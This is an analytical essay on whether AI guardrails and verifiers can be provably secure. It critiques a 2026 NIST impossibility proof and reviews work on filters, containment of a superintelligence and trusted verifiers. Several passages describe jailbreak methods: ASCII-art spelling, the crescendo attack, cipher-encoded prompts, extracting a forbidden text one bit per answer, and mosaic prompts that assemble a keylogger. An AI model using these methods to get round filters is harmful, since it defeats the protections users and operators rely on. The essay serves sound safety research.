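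For some security properties, no verifier can be both sound and complete, even if it is allowed to run forever on insecure programs. Suppose a program is secure if it never outputs a certain password, and suppose a sound and complete verifier existed for this property. We could run the verifier while also running the program on every possible input, a few steps at a time. Either the verifier would eventually report that the program is secure, or the password would eventually appear. We could therefore decide whether any program is secure, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

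For the more common kind of requirement, that something must never happen, a test with unlimited time can eventually expose every insecure program, but it never finishes on a secure one. Anyone who wants a guarantee for arbitrary programs therefore has to accept a verifier that rejects some secure ones. For a requirement that something must eventually happen, such as a program erasing a key, a test can eventually confirm every program that meets the requirement but never finishes on some that don't, as with halting.

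### Simpler permissions and imperfect scanners

One response to the undecidability of safety was to restrict the systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for deciding safety in mono-operational systems, where each command performs only one operation. The Turing machine construction fails there because it has to create a subject and give it rights in the same command. In a mono-operational system, a new subject starts without any rights, so new subjects are interchangeable in later commands and an attacker gains nothing by creating many. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right, so a program can check safety by trying every sequence up to that length.

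The original proof had a gap. Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that it treats the removal of rights as irrelevant, although deleting a right and then entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. They supplied a corrected proof.

Even for these simple systems, the problem is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input. It is therefore decidable, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. A short list of commands that leads to a leak is enough to prove such a system unsafe, although the list may be hard to find. Harrison and his co-authors thought that probably no proof system has a similarly short proof of safety for every safe system.

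They also admitted that mono-operational systems are "not terribly realistic". In their model of Unix permissions, even creating a file takes two operations, one for the file and one for its owner's right. Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* list safety as also undecidable for monotonic systems, whose commands never remove anything.

The take-grant model, which Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder helped to develop, proved more useful. Its designers fixed the rules in advance. A subject with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights. Because a right can spread only through take and grant connections, one can decide who might obtain it by tracing paths in a diagram. *Foundational Results*, a chapter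 of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, notes that the algorithm for such a system appeared in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof, and takes time proportional to the size of the system. Because the rules are fixed, the designer of such a system cannot add other kinds of commands.

Makers of virus scanners accepted errors instead. When Chess and White wrote, every widely used scanner raised false alarms about some harmless files, because it looked for approximate signs such as a particular string of bits in a particular place. An enormous number of possible files would trigger an alarm, but hardly any of them exist on anyone's computer. As a practical standard, Chess and White suggest that a scanner should catch every viable form of a known virus and falsely flag very few of the programs people actually have. This is much weaker than perfect security, because it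 allows the scanner to miss a virus that nobody has seen before.

A defence can also avoid misses by blocking everything doubtful, but this makes the system less useful. Cohen considered systems that track which users have influenced each file. Exact tracking takes too much computation, so such a system has to overestimate the danger and block some harmless sharing. He argued that it would tend towards isolating its users from one another completely, and concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy known at the time. Isolation protects users from each other's viruses by preventing them from exchanging programs, just as refusing every prompt would make a chatbot safe.

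### A kernel written to be proved

Harrison and his co-authors did not think that their theorem should "dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". They compared it with a known result about grammars. No algorithm can decide for every grammar of a common type whether it is ambiguous, meaning that it allows some text to be parsed in two ways. But most programming languages have grammars that pass a stricter test, which only unambiguous grammars can pass. Language designers can choose a grammar that passes this test.

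The developers of seL4 applied this approach to a kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control over the hardware, where a single bug can cause any amount of damage. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof that seL4's code does only what its specification allows. A program called Isabelle checked most of the proof, and other automated tools extended it from the source code to the compiled program that the processor runs. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, that no malformed request can subvert it, and that every request to it eventually finishes. The developers therefore settled a halting question for this program, although no algorithm settles it for all programs.

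Klein and colleagues also proved three security properties. Authority confinement means that no subject can gain more rights than a given policy allows, which is close to the safety question of 1976. Integrity means that a subject cannot change anything without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it cannot read anything without authorisation. Authority confinement holds only for suitable policies, which, among other things, must not let an untrusted subject grant rights to subjects outside its own group. The developers could state conditions under which the answer is always "safe", so they did not need an algorithm for all policies.

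They wrote the kernel with the proof in mind. Most requests go through a checking phase that changes nothing, then an execution phase that cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work. The verified version runs on one processor and responds to interrupts (signals from devices) only at selected points. Programs outside the kernel decide how to divide memory, so the proof only has to show that the kernel carries out their decisions correctly.

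These choices slowed ordinary use only slightly. Passing a message between two programs took 227 processor cycles in the verified version, compared with 188 in the fastest unverified one. The choices had a larger effect on the longest possible delay before the kernel handles an interrupt, which was about ten times what the developers thought achievable.

The research group Trustworthy Systems reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code and took 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years, including the development of new methods and tools. Klein and his co-authors count only 2.2 person-years for writing the kernel itself. Later proofs took much less work because they could build on the earlier ones. The proofs of authority confinement and integrity together took 7.4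 person-months. Changes to the kernel require new proof work, and a redesign of the part that decides which program runs next took nine person-months.

All these results depend on the developers' assumptions that the hardware works as documented and that the start-up code, some handwritten low-level code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. An attacker who overheats the processor, for example, is outside the threat model. The specification may also be wrong or incomplete, and the seL4 project warns that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers.

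Under those assumptions, the integrity theorem holds for any program an untrusted user runs on the kernel. No algorithm can determine in general what such a program will do, or whether it is a virus. The kernel can protect integrity without this information because it checks each request against the program's rights. For the same reason, a program gains nothing by calling a virus detector before it attacks.

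## The 2026 proof that no finite set of guardrails is secure

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 applies Chaitin's theorem to prompts. Chaitin showed that a proof system cannot prove that any string has a Kolmogorov complexity much greater than the system's own length. Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. His preprint of December 2025 sets out the argument in full, and its abstract describes the method as extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. The abstract of his journal article, published on 14 May 2026, no longer mentions Gödel and refers only to "information-theoretic limitations".

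As of early October 2026, no other researcher seems to have published a criticism or defence of the proof. The objections below come from reading the preprint line by line, and Vassilev has not had a chance to answer them.

### The policy and the checker

A company that runs a chatbot has a policy, Π, that determines which prompts are unacceptable. Ω is the set of all prompts, meaning all strings of any length. Γ is the set of prompts that the policy, in Vassilev's words, "deems unacceptable and blocks". The preprint treats checking the model's answer before release the same way as checking the prompt, since in both cases the user either gets the answer or does not.

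A checker, C, takes a statement T and a text p, and returns 1 if T is true and p is a proof of T that C can verify. Vassilev uses "checker" for every kind of guardrail, including training data cleaning, model monitoring, filters that run beside the model and network protections.

An actual guardrail, such as a filter that searches for a forbidden word, receives a prompt and either blocks it or lets it pass. It doesn't receive a statement or a proof. To apply a theorem about proofs, somebody has to specify which statement the guardrail must prove before it blocks a prompt x. Vassilev suggests a natural candidate, "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable". A guardrail that blocked only prompts for which it had a proof of that statement would let through any prohibited prompt without one. That would connect incompleteness to an attack, but the proof of the theorem uses a different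 statement.

The definition of Γ is also unclear, because the prompts a policy deems unacceptable are the ones the company wants to stop, which may differ from the ones the system actually blocks. A jailbreak is a prompt that the company wants to stop but the system doesn't block, so if Γ contains only blocked prompts, it contains no jailbreaks. The argument makes more sense if Γ contains every prompt the company wants to stop, whether or not the guardrails succeed, so the rest of this discussion uses that definition.

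Proposition 1 states that Γ is infinite. If Γ were finite, it would have a longest prompt. Vassilev puts harmless text in front of that prompt: "I would like to get some information about the weather. Ignore this." The model ignores this text and processes the rest, so the new prompt also belongs to Γ. But it is longer than the longest prompt in Γ, which is a contradiction.

This argument works if the policy prohibits prompts by their meaning, because a company that prohibits requests for bomb-making instructions will also prohibit the same requests with a preamble added. It fails if the policy prohibits only a hundred exact sentences, since Γ then has a hundred members. The proposition therefore needs a premise about the policy, which most real policies would satisfy if prompts could have any length.

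### Theorem 2 and its algorithm

According to Theorem 2, for every checker there is a truth it cannot prove. To prove this, Vassilev picks a whole number *n* and considers, for each prompt x in Γ, the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", which means that K(x) exceeds *n*.

1. There are only finitely many programs of up to *n* bits, and each outputs at most one string. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in it.
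2. Algorithm 1 goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs in order of length. If the checker accepts a proof that some x has a complexity above *n*, the algorithm outputs that x and stops.
3. Apart from the number *n*, Algorithm 1 has a fixed length, so for a large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. It therefore cannot output a string with a complexity above *n*, and it never stops.
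4. If the checker could prove every true statement of this kind, Algorithm 1 would find a proof and stop. So there are true statements that the checker cannot prove.

This is Chaitin's argument, restricted to prohibited prompts. The fixed part of Algorithm 1 has to include the checker, which may be very long, and Vassilev does not specify its length. This does not affect the argument, because prompts have no length limit and *n* can be as large as necessary.

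Step 2 is harder to accept. Algorithm 1 goes through the prohibited prompts up to a certain length and then moves on, so it must be able to tell them from the acceptable ones. A company could run the same procedure on every incoming prompt and block exactly the prohibited ones. As written, the proof therefore assumes the perfect filter it is supposed to rule out.

The proof can easily be repaired by letting Algorithm 1 search all prompts instead of only those in Γ. By Chaitin's theorem, no string can be proved to have such high complexity, and this includes the prohibited prompts. The repaired theorem is true even if no program can recognise Γ, but it has nothing to do with prohibition, because the same argument proves that infinitely many acceptable prompts have a high complexity that the checker cannot prove. Vassilev's Theorem 4 extends the result to all prompts, as a limit on what AI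 systems can prove in general.

### From an unprovable statement to a jailbreak

After the proof, Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". Theorem 2 does not imply this, because it concerns only the length of the programs that output x, not whether a guardrail blocks x or whether the model would answer it.

Suppose a company's policy prohibits every prompt that contains the word "bomb", and its guardrail searches for that word. Γ is infinite, and a program can easily recognise its members. Suppose also that the checker is one million bits long, as in the earlier example of Chaitin's theorem, and that a prompt consists of "bomb" followed by the results of 2,000,000 coin tosses. The prompt's complexity is almost certainly above 1,010,100, and the checker cannot prove this. The premises and conclusion of Theorem 2 all hold, yet the guardrail finds "bomb"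 in the first four characters and blocks the prompt, as it does every other prompt in Γ.

Few companies would want this policy, since it blocks a historian's question about the atomic bomb but lets "b0mb" through. A company presumably wants to withhold instructions for building a bomb, and turning that aim into a rule is the difficult part. But Vassilev's claim covers every policy, so a single policy with a perfect guardrail refutes it, and Theorem 2 does not distinguish easy policies from hard ones.

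The prompts that the theorem covers also look nothing like attacks. Vassilev's example, "Please give me instructions for making a bomb", is 45 characters, or 360 bits, long. A program can output the sentence by containing it, so the sentence's complexity is at most 360 bits plus the length of a print instruction. The proof requires *n* to exceed the length of Algorithm 1, including the checker. If the checker contains a safety classifier with a billion 16-bit weights, *n* must exceed 16 billion, and a prompt with a complexity that high is at least about two gigabytes long.

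Even if Vassilev had found a prohibited prompt x for which nobody can prove "x is prohibited", an attack would work only against a guardrail that lets through everything it cannot prove to be prohibited. A stricter guardrail would let through only what it can prove to be acceptable. It would block some harmless prompts, but the unprovable cases would not cause a breach.

In Cohen's argument about viruses, the program runs the detector and does the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so the detector has to be wrong about it. Vassilev's argument has no such connection between the complexity of x and the guardrail's verdict on x.

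Theorem 2 therefore does not establish any of the three readings of "unattainable". It does not produce a successful attack on any system, so systems that are both secure and useful may exist. It shows that some truths lack a proof, but those truths are about the lengths of programs, and a proof that a particular chatbot is secure may still exist. It does not show how hard it would be to find a secure system.

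### Finite context windows

Real chatbots accept only prompts that fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. This makes the set of possible prompts finite, but Vassilev notes that it is still far too large to test completely. Theorem 3 is meant to extend Theorem 2 to such systems, and its proof has two cases.

In one case, programs of at most *n* bits can output every prohibited prompt that fits into the window. The statement that *x* has complexity above *n* is then false for every such prompt *x*. Vassilev observes that the checker will not accept a proof of this statement and considers the theorem satisfied. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove, and a false one, such as this or "2 + 2 = 5", does not meet that requirement.

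In the other case, at least one prohibited prompt has a complexity above *n*. Vassilev repeats the earlier argument that the algorithm becomes much shorter than *n* "as n grows", but *n* cannot grow indefinitely with a finite window. Suppose the window holds one million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and each has four characters, the average Vassilev uses. The longest prompts then have 32 million bits, and no prompt has a complexity much above that. Once *n* is larger, no prompt satisfies the statement and the proof returns to the first case. If the checker has 16 billion bits, every *n* above the algorithm's length is far too large, so the argument does not yield an unprovable truth.

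It does yield one for a small checker. If the whole algorithm takes one million bits, *n* can be two million. Almost all strings that fill the window have a complexity above two million, and the checker cannot prove this for any of them. If some of those strings are prohibited, the proof works, but its conclusion is only about complexity.

Vassilev states Theorem 3 for any checker, but it is false for some checkers if the truth they cannot prove has to be of the form "K(x) exceeds *n*", as in the proof. Suppose a checker has an axiom that gives the exact number of programs of up to 33 million bits that eventually stop, a number that fits into about four megabytes. By the method described earlier for 900,000-bit programs, the checker can then prove every true statement of this form about every prompt in the window. Nobody could find out the number in practice, but a theorem about all checkers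 has to hold for this one.

### Finite rules and infinitely many prompts

In its announcement, NIST suggests a simpler argument than the theorem's, that a finite number of rules cannot cover infinitely many prompts. It describes Gödel's work as showing the limits of "a system built on a finite number of rules" and calls guardrails "just such a system". Vassilev makes a similar comparison in preparing for Theorem 3, saying that a policy has far fewer guardrails than there are potentially adversarial prompts.

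*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which deals with guardrails between a language model and the computer it operates, proves that no finite blacklist can block every member of an infinite set of dangerous programs. The argument is correct for lists, because each entry blocks only one program. But a single rule, such as "Block every prompt that contains the word 'bomb'", can cover infinitely many prompts, just as checking the last digit is enough to sort all whole numbers into even and odd.

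Gödel's theorem does not depend on the number of axioms being finite. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms and is incomplete. A theory with only a few axioms can be complete, such as the theory of orderings that, like the ordering of the fractions, have no first or last element and always have another element between any two.

A filter that always reaches a verdict and never makes a mistake is possible if and only if a program can decide which prompts are prohibited, because that program would be the filter. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) similarly states that, for a language model that can generate any text, an exact guard on its outputs exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, a guard can still stop every prohibited output, but it will also stop infinitely many permitted ones.

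Undecidable policies exist because there are far more sets of prompts than programs to decide them. By a diagonal argument, the sets of prompts can't all be put into one endless list, as programs can. A similar shortage arises with a finite window. If M different prompts are short enough to fit into it, there are 2^M ways to divide them into prohibited and acceptable ones, but fewer than 2^(G+1) filters of up to G bits. In the example above, M is about 2^32,000,000, so almost none of the divisions has an exact filter small enough to store anywhere.

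This is probably the strongest version of the comparison between few rules and many prompts, but it still does not settle the matter for an actual company, because a company does not choose its policy at random from all possible sets of prompts. If it can write the policy down precisely, the policy is one of the rare sets with a short description. Some of those sets are decidable, such as the prompts that contain a certain word, and others are not, such as the programs that eventually stop. An impossibility proof for guardrails has to show that a particular policy that somebody has reason to adopt is undecidable.

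### No recipe for attackers

Vassilev points out that neither proof tells attackers how to construct an adversarial prompt. He concludes that defenders still have room to improve, because a prompt that worked against the old rules may not work against the updated ones. The lack of a method is no objection to the proof, since mathematicians often prove that something exists without being able to produce an example. The problem is that the proof establishes the existence of a prompt whose complexity can't be proved, and such a prompt need not be an attack.

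He also criticises earlier impossibility results for relying on strong assumptions, and calls his own "the strongest and most general" because they assume only that AI systems use computation. That generality makes the conclusion about jailbreaks less plausible, because the assumption also covers a chatbot that refuses every prompt, which nobody can jailbreak.

Known attacks support his practical advice better than the argument from Gödel does. The preprint cites a jailbreak that spells out forbidden words as pictures made of keyboard characters, and the "crescendo" attack, which starts with harmless questions and escalates by referring to the model's own replies. Developers who have seen their filters fail like this have good reason to search for further weaknesses and plan for the next breach.

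In NIST's announcement, Vassilev also argues that human language makes checks based on a finite set of rules "infinitely ambiguous". This argument does not need infinitely many prompts, since one sentence that both a historian and a thief might send is enough. Ambiguity forces a filter to make some mistakes, but the filter can still block the thief by refusing both of them.

The difference between the theorem and the evidence matters when judging the announcement's advice that developers abandon a "one and done" security model. For a general-purpose chatbot, the record of attacks is a good argument for following that advice. But if a museum's chatbot gives only two hundred fixed answers, its developers could finish the job of keeping prohibited answers out, and Vassilev's theorem does not imply otherwise.

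### How the result was reported

The headline of NIST's announcement says only that the proof "supports" a transition to continuous monitoring and updates. The text makes the stronger claim that, whatever rules an AI system has, some prompt can get the system to break them, and that "it's just a matter of finding it".

Vassilev's explanation of Gödel in the announcement is also inaccurate. He describes adding statements to a theory "to address the contradictions you encounter", only for the same thing to happen again. New axioms cannot remove a contradiction, because all the old proofs remain valid. They can only supply missing proofs. Help Net Security repeated the mistake, writing that added statements produce "fresh contradictions". It also cited attacks that bypass guardrails through fine-tuning (further training) as support. Such attacks change the model's weights, whereas Vassilev's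 theorems are about prompts.

The result soon appeared in marketing. ARYA Labs' *The Ex-IBM Chief AI Officer Who Left in 2022* (2026) is a press release for a "safety kernel" that runs outside the AI agent it controls. It presents the NIST proof as a result about "in-model guardrails" and uses it to argue for moving enforcement outside the model. But Vassilev's definition of a checker includes programs that run alongside the model and protections at the network and system levels. If the theorem defeated every guardrail within that definition, it would defeat this product too.

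### Gödel's sentence as an adversarial example

Qi and Han had already linked Gödel to adversarial attacks in *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020). They claimed that the sentence Gödel constructed is an adversarial example that neither more data nor a better learning algorithm can eliminate, a conclusion they reached by redefining "adversarial example".

They call any function that assigns labels to objects an "explanation", and they call an explanation natural if it fits how humans understand reality. Several natural explanations may agree with the same data, and they define an adversarial example as, roughly, an object on which such explanations disagree. They mention that Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity both fit what people had observed on Earth before 1887. A particle moving at almost the speed of light would therefore be an adversarial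 example for the data of that time, even though nobody had tampered with it and no model had misclassified it.

For their main example, Qi and Han built a data set of millions of logical formulas in two classes. Formulas in the first class are always true, and those in the second are always false. A small system with four axioms can prove every formula in the first class and none in the second, so the labels could mean "true" and "false" or "provable" and "unprovable". Peirce's law (if "p implies q" implies p, then p) is always true, because when p is true the conclusion holds, and when p is false "p implies q" is true and does not imply p, so the condition fails. But the four axioms cannot prove it. It therefore belongs in the first class if the labels are about truth and in the second if they are about provability.

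Gödel's sentence does the same for arithmetic. Adding it to the theory as an axiom produces a new Gödel sentence, so some true statements always remain unprovable.

Gödel's sentence is not an adversarial example under the usual definition, because nobody has changed an input and no model has given a wrong output. The ambiguity also ends once somebody specifies which label they want. A classifier meant to recognise provable sentences is correct if it answers "unprovable" for Gödel's sentence. Qi and Han are right that data may not show which of two rules a teacher had in mind, but their physics example shows this without Gödel. They justify their new definition by noting that some unaltered photographs also fool classifiers, but in those cases a model gives a wrong answer, which their definition does not require.

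Qi and Han also prove an undecidability theorem about learning algorithms, which receive examples from a target program and output a program of their own. No algorithm can decide in every case whether the learned program computes the same function as the target. To prove this, they take any two programs and a learning algorithm that ignores its examples and always outputs the second program. This learning algorithm learns the first program correctly if and only if the two programs compute the same function, and an algorithm that could always decide whether they do would solve the halting problem.

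The proof is valid, but it relies on a learning algorithm that does not learn. It also requires agreement with the target on every possible input, which is much stricter than robustness to small changes in one photograph. Qi and Han concede that an algorithm might happen to learn the desired rule. Their theorem limits what a general method can determine about learning algorithms, and it does not imply that any particular classifier is vulnerable to attack.

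### Gödel as a theorem and as an analogy

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) similarly argues that unprovable statements make attacks possible. It considers language models combined with a formal verifier, a program that checks the model's proofs. Some true statements will always lack a proof that the verifier can certify, and the paper argues that an adversary could exploit these gaps to make the system run forever, fail or produce incorrect results. The system could run forever if it has no time limit. With a time limit, a sound verifier that has not received a proof withholds its approval. An attacker could get a false statement approved only if the verifier were unsound, and incompleteness does not make it unsound.

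By contrast, *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) does not use Gödel's theorems in its proofs. The paper treats a language model as a group of components that each hold part of the relevant knowledge and compete to influence the answer. Its first theorem states that, under certain conditions, no way of combining their contributions can do all four of the following: report the knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the components supplied, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best answer the knowledge supports. The proof uses a result from auction theory, and the proofs of two related theorems use inequalities about convex functions.

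In the current version of the paper, Karpowicz calls the comparison with Gödel "a historical analogy for orientation" and states that the results are neither reductions to Gödel's theorems nor corollaries of them. Karpowicz also limits the first theorem to cases where the components compete over a fact that they all hold. Without that competition, the four properties need not conflict. Karpowicz adds that even where the theorem applies, it does not prove that the model's answer is false.

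## Undecidability proofs about AI programs and their outputs

An impossibility proof for guardrails needs an undecidable policy that somebody has reason to adopt, such as a ban on malware. Many chatbots write computer programs, and their owners do not want those programs to encrypt a victim's files for ransom, for example. Whether a program does this depends on what happens when it runs, so Rice's theorem applies.

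### Filters for programs

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a function that returns a permissible text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permissible one, such as "I am unable to answer". Some policies concern only a text's wording, such as a ban on certain insults. Others concern its meaning, and the paper treats a program's meaning as what the program computes.

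Rice's theorem rules out a filter that passes every harmless program and blocks every harmful one, whether the filter is a set of written rules or a neural network. The reduction is the same as for the word "password", but here the program first runs p on x in a simulation that cannot touch any files, then encrypts every file on the computer. This program is harmful if and only if p stops on x.

A filter can avoid this result by blocking all programs. The proof by Glukhov and colleagues uses the fact that an algorithm can recognise whether a text is a program in a given notation. A filter can use the same fact to refuse every such text, so that it never releases malware in that notation. A real filter would have to block more, because users can ask for the same procedure in plain English.

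A less drastic filter passes only programs that come with a valid proof of harmlessness, an approach computer scientists call proof-carrying code. Checking the proof line by line always finishes, and if the proof system proves only truths, no harmful program gets through. But as Gumbau Mezquita notes, the filter blocks harmless programs whose proofs are too long for the checker. It also blocks some that have no proof at all. A company that sells a programming assistant may accept this if most of the programs its customers want have short proofs, but Rice's theorem does not determine whether they do.

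Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" in practice, because real computers have finite memory and models write texts of limited length. They cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is still hard, and offer a second proof that works for texts of limited length.

### Harmless answers that carry harmful ones

The second proof is about codes. A user who can decode an encoded bomb recipe can read the recipe, so Glukhov and his co-authors require a filter to treat the encoded and plain versions alike whenever the user knows the code. They also assume that the model can follow instructions to encode its answers. In one of their examples, the user's prompt contains "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo", which becomes "allanimalsareequal" if you move each letter back three places in the alphabet.

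Suppose a policy permits some texts and prohibits others. For any permitted text and any prohibited one, some reversible code turns the prohibited text into the permitted one. When the model outputs the permitted text, the filter cannot rule out that it is the prohibited text in code and that the user knows the code. The policy would have to prohibit the permitted text, which is a contradiction. Glukhov and his co-authors conclude that a policy of this kind must permit everything or nothing.

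This standard is too strict for a filter. It would prohibit "The museum opens at ten" because the sentence could stand for a bomb recipe in somebody's private code. But a user who had set up such a code would already have the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually do not know the prohibited text in advance and would have to use a general method such as encryption. Whether a filter can recognise encrypted text depends on cryptography.

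Another attack in the same paper does give the user something new. Suppose the filter permits only the answers "yes" and "no". The user asks the model to work out the prohibited text, convert it into bits and answer "yes" if the first bit is 1. In a new conversation he asks for the second bit, and so on. A text of 1,000 characters with 8 bits each takes 8,000 questions. A filter that checks each answer separately can't detect the text, because every answer is a permitted "yes" or "no". The attack needs a model that can produce the prohibited text and follow the instructions reliably. In 2023, Glukhov and his co-authors thought GPT-4 would struggle to do this.

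Users can also split a harmful request into harmless ones, which the paper calls a mosaic prompt. To obtain a keylogger, a program that secretly records what somebody types, a user could ask separately for an email inviting the recipient to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file to a remote server. Each piece has ordinary uses, and the user can combine them. This attack does not depend on undecidability, since it can work even if the filter classifies every piece correctly. It is not a breach under a threat model that covers only harmful answers. If the threat model also covers the assembled keylogger, a filter that judges answers one by one can prevent the breach only by refusing a great many ordinary requests.

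Glukhov and his co-authors describe a system that resists these attacks by accepting only prompts from an approved list and giving only approved answers. If each prompt always gets the same answer, a lookup table can replace the model, and no user can ask for a single bit of an answer. This is essentially the museum chatbot with its two hundred questions, and they admit that it would be far less useful than a language model.

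### Containing a superintelligence

A filter on programs assumes that someone else will run them. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) considers a machine that acts on the world itself. This superintelligence is hypothetical and far more intelligent than any human. It runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and its output affects the world. It is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise.

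The control strategy first has to determine whether R will harm humans on input D. Alfonseca and his co-authors prove by another reduction that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. Their program HaltHarm runs a program T on an input I in isolation and then harms humans, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops on I.

The proof is valid for arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate every program, that D can contain any program, and that R's language has at least one operation that harms humans. The first assumption requires unlimited memory.

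These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion, which requires a machine that will actually carry out HaltHarm when HaltHarm appears in its input. A machine can have great computing power without doing this. For example, it could simulate any program it receives, including HaltHarm, and display only the number of steps so far. Its programming language may well contain a harmful operation that it never carries out in the real world. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly infers from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable, but we can predict that the step-counting machine will only display numbers, even though it can run any program.

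Even if R does carry out HaltHarm, the proof rules out only a control strategy that predicts harm before R starts. A guard could instead let T run for any length of time and intervene when R attempts the harmful operation, much as the seL4 kernel checks requests when programs make them. This is easy in the paper's model because the harmful operation is explicit, but in the real world somebody would have to recognise harmful actions, including those made up of many harmless-looking steps. That may be extremely difficult, but not because of the halting problem.

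Alfonseca and his co-authors reject formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs, while a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world. However, seL4's developers wrote their kernel mostly in C, a general-purpose language, and proved that its guarantees hold whatever requests other programs send. General-purpose languages can express every program, including those that are easy to verify.

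They illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very small Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, about 40 machines with five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Mathematicians could settle these machines even though no algorithm can settle every machine of every size.

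Alfonseca and his co-authors are more cautious in their closing discussion than in their title. They observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war, and they say that computability theory cannot determine whether a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense.

### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

A verifier can avoid mistakes by declining to answer hard questions. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper from a 2026 conference on responsible computing, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, even if it may answer "don't know". An accurate system never gives a wrong answer. A group of people trusts a system, in the paper's sense, if they assume that it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has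 some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Let A be a system that examines programs and tries to determine whether they stop on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that A cannot classify. G takes as input a program P and a record of a run of A.

1. G checks whether the record shows A examining P and concluding that P always stops. If not, G stops.
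2. If the record does show this, G runs P with the same program and record as input, and then outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has concluded that P always stops. But A can never conclude that G always stops. If it did, somebody could give G its own text and the record of A's run. G would then run itself on that same input and return something different from its own output, which is impossible.

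Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G always stops, while A has to answer "don't know". If A's developers add the answer for G, there will be another program for which the new system can't determine whether it stops.

This does not show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does. People solve the problem by assuming that A is accurate, and a second AI system with the same assumption could write the same proof. If the assumption is false, the proof fails for both. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single problem that a human can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan note that such a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

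Unlike the other arguments from the halting problem, this one also works under a time limit. It uses a program that queries A about whether the program itself will stop within N steps, then stops if A answers "no" and runs forever otherwise. If A answers "no" well before N steps, the program stops in time and A is wrong. A "yes" is also wrong, because the program then runs forever. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know" or take nearly N steps to respond. Yet anyone who trusts A can prove at once that the program does not stop within N steps. If N is 10^18, a computer that performs three billion steps per second needs about ten years, so an accurate system with an hour to answer has to abstain. The result applies to a single system with finite resources, but the problem that system cannot solve contains a copy of it.

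Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar theorem about harm. Their program, like Cohen's virus, does harm only if A classifies it as harmless. An accurate A that always finishes will never do so, so the program never harms anyone. A company that runs only programs A has approved would be unable to use this one but would suffer no breach.

Allowing A to express uncertainty does not help it classify every program either. Suppose A answers "halts" with some probability, which must be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A on its own code many times to estimate how often A answers "halts". The program usually runs forever if this is more than half the time and halts if it is less. If A ever answers "halts", its probability is too far from the true one. If it never does, it fails to identify a program that halts with a probability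 of at least 0.99.

### Finite systems of every size

All real hardware is finite, and exhaustive search can in principle settle any question about a finite system. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such a search still cannot guarantee safety, because the guarantee would have to cover all possible finite hardware. The argument uses a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

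A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers, some of which can send messages to others. A sentence of first-order logic can state, for example, that every computer can send a message to at least one other. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, a sentence can describe a complete run of M as a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each cell of the tape. The sentence specifies the starting position, requires each row to follow from the previous one by M's rules, and states that M eventually reaches its final state. If M stops, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M runs forever, the sentence is true in no finite structure, so its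 negation is true in every finite structure. A program that listed all such negations would therefore also list the machines that never stop, which no program can do.

The theorem depends on structures of unlimited size, because M may take any number of steps before it stops. It does not apply to a single bounded system, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed finite structure is safe. Gumbau Mezquita considers this insufficient because a self-modifying AI may change its configuration. But if the AI's memory is bounded, it and its future versions have a finite number of possible states, and the search can cover them all. The search may take far too long, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that even fixed environments can require an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. This resource limit need not apply to a system designed to be easy to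 check.

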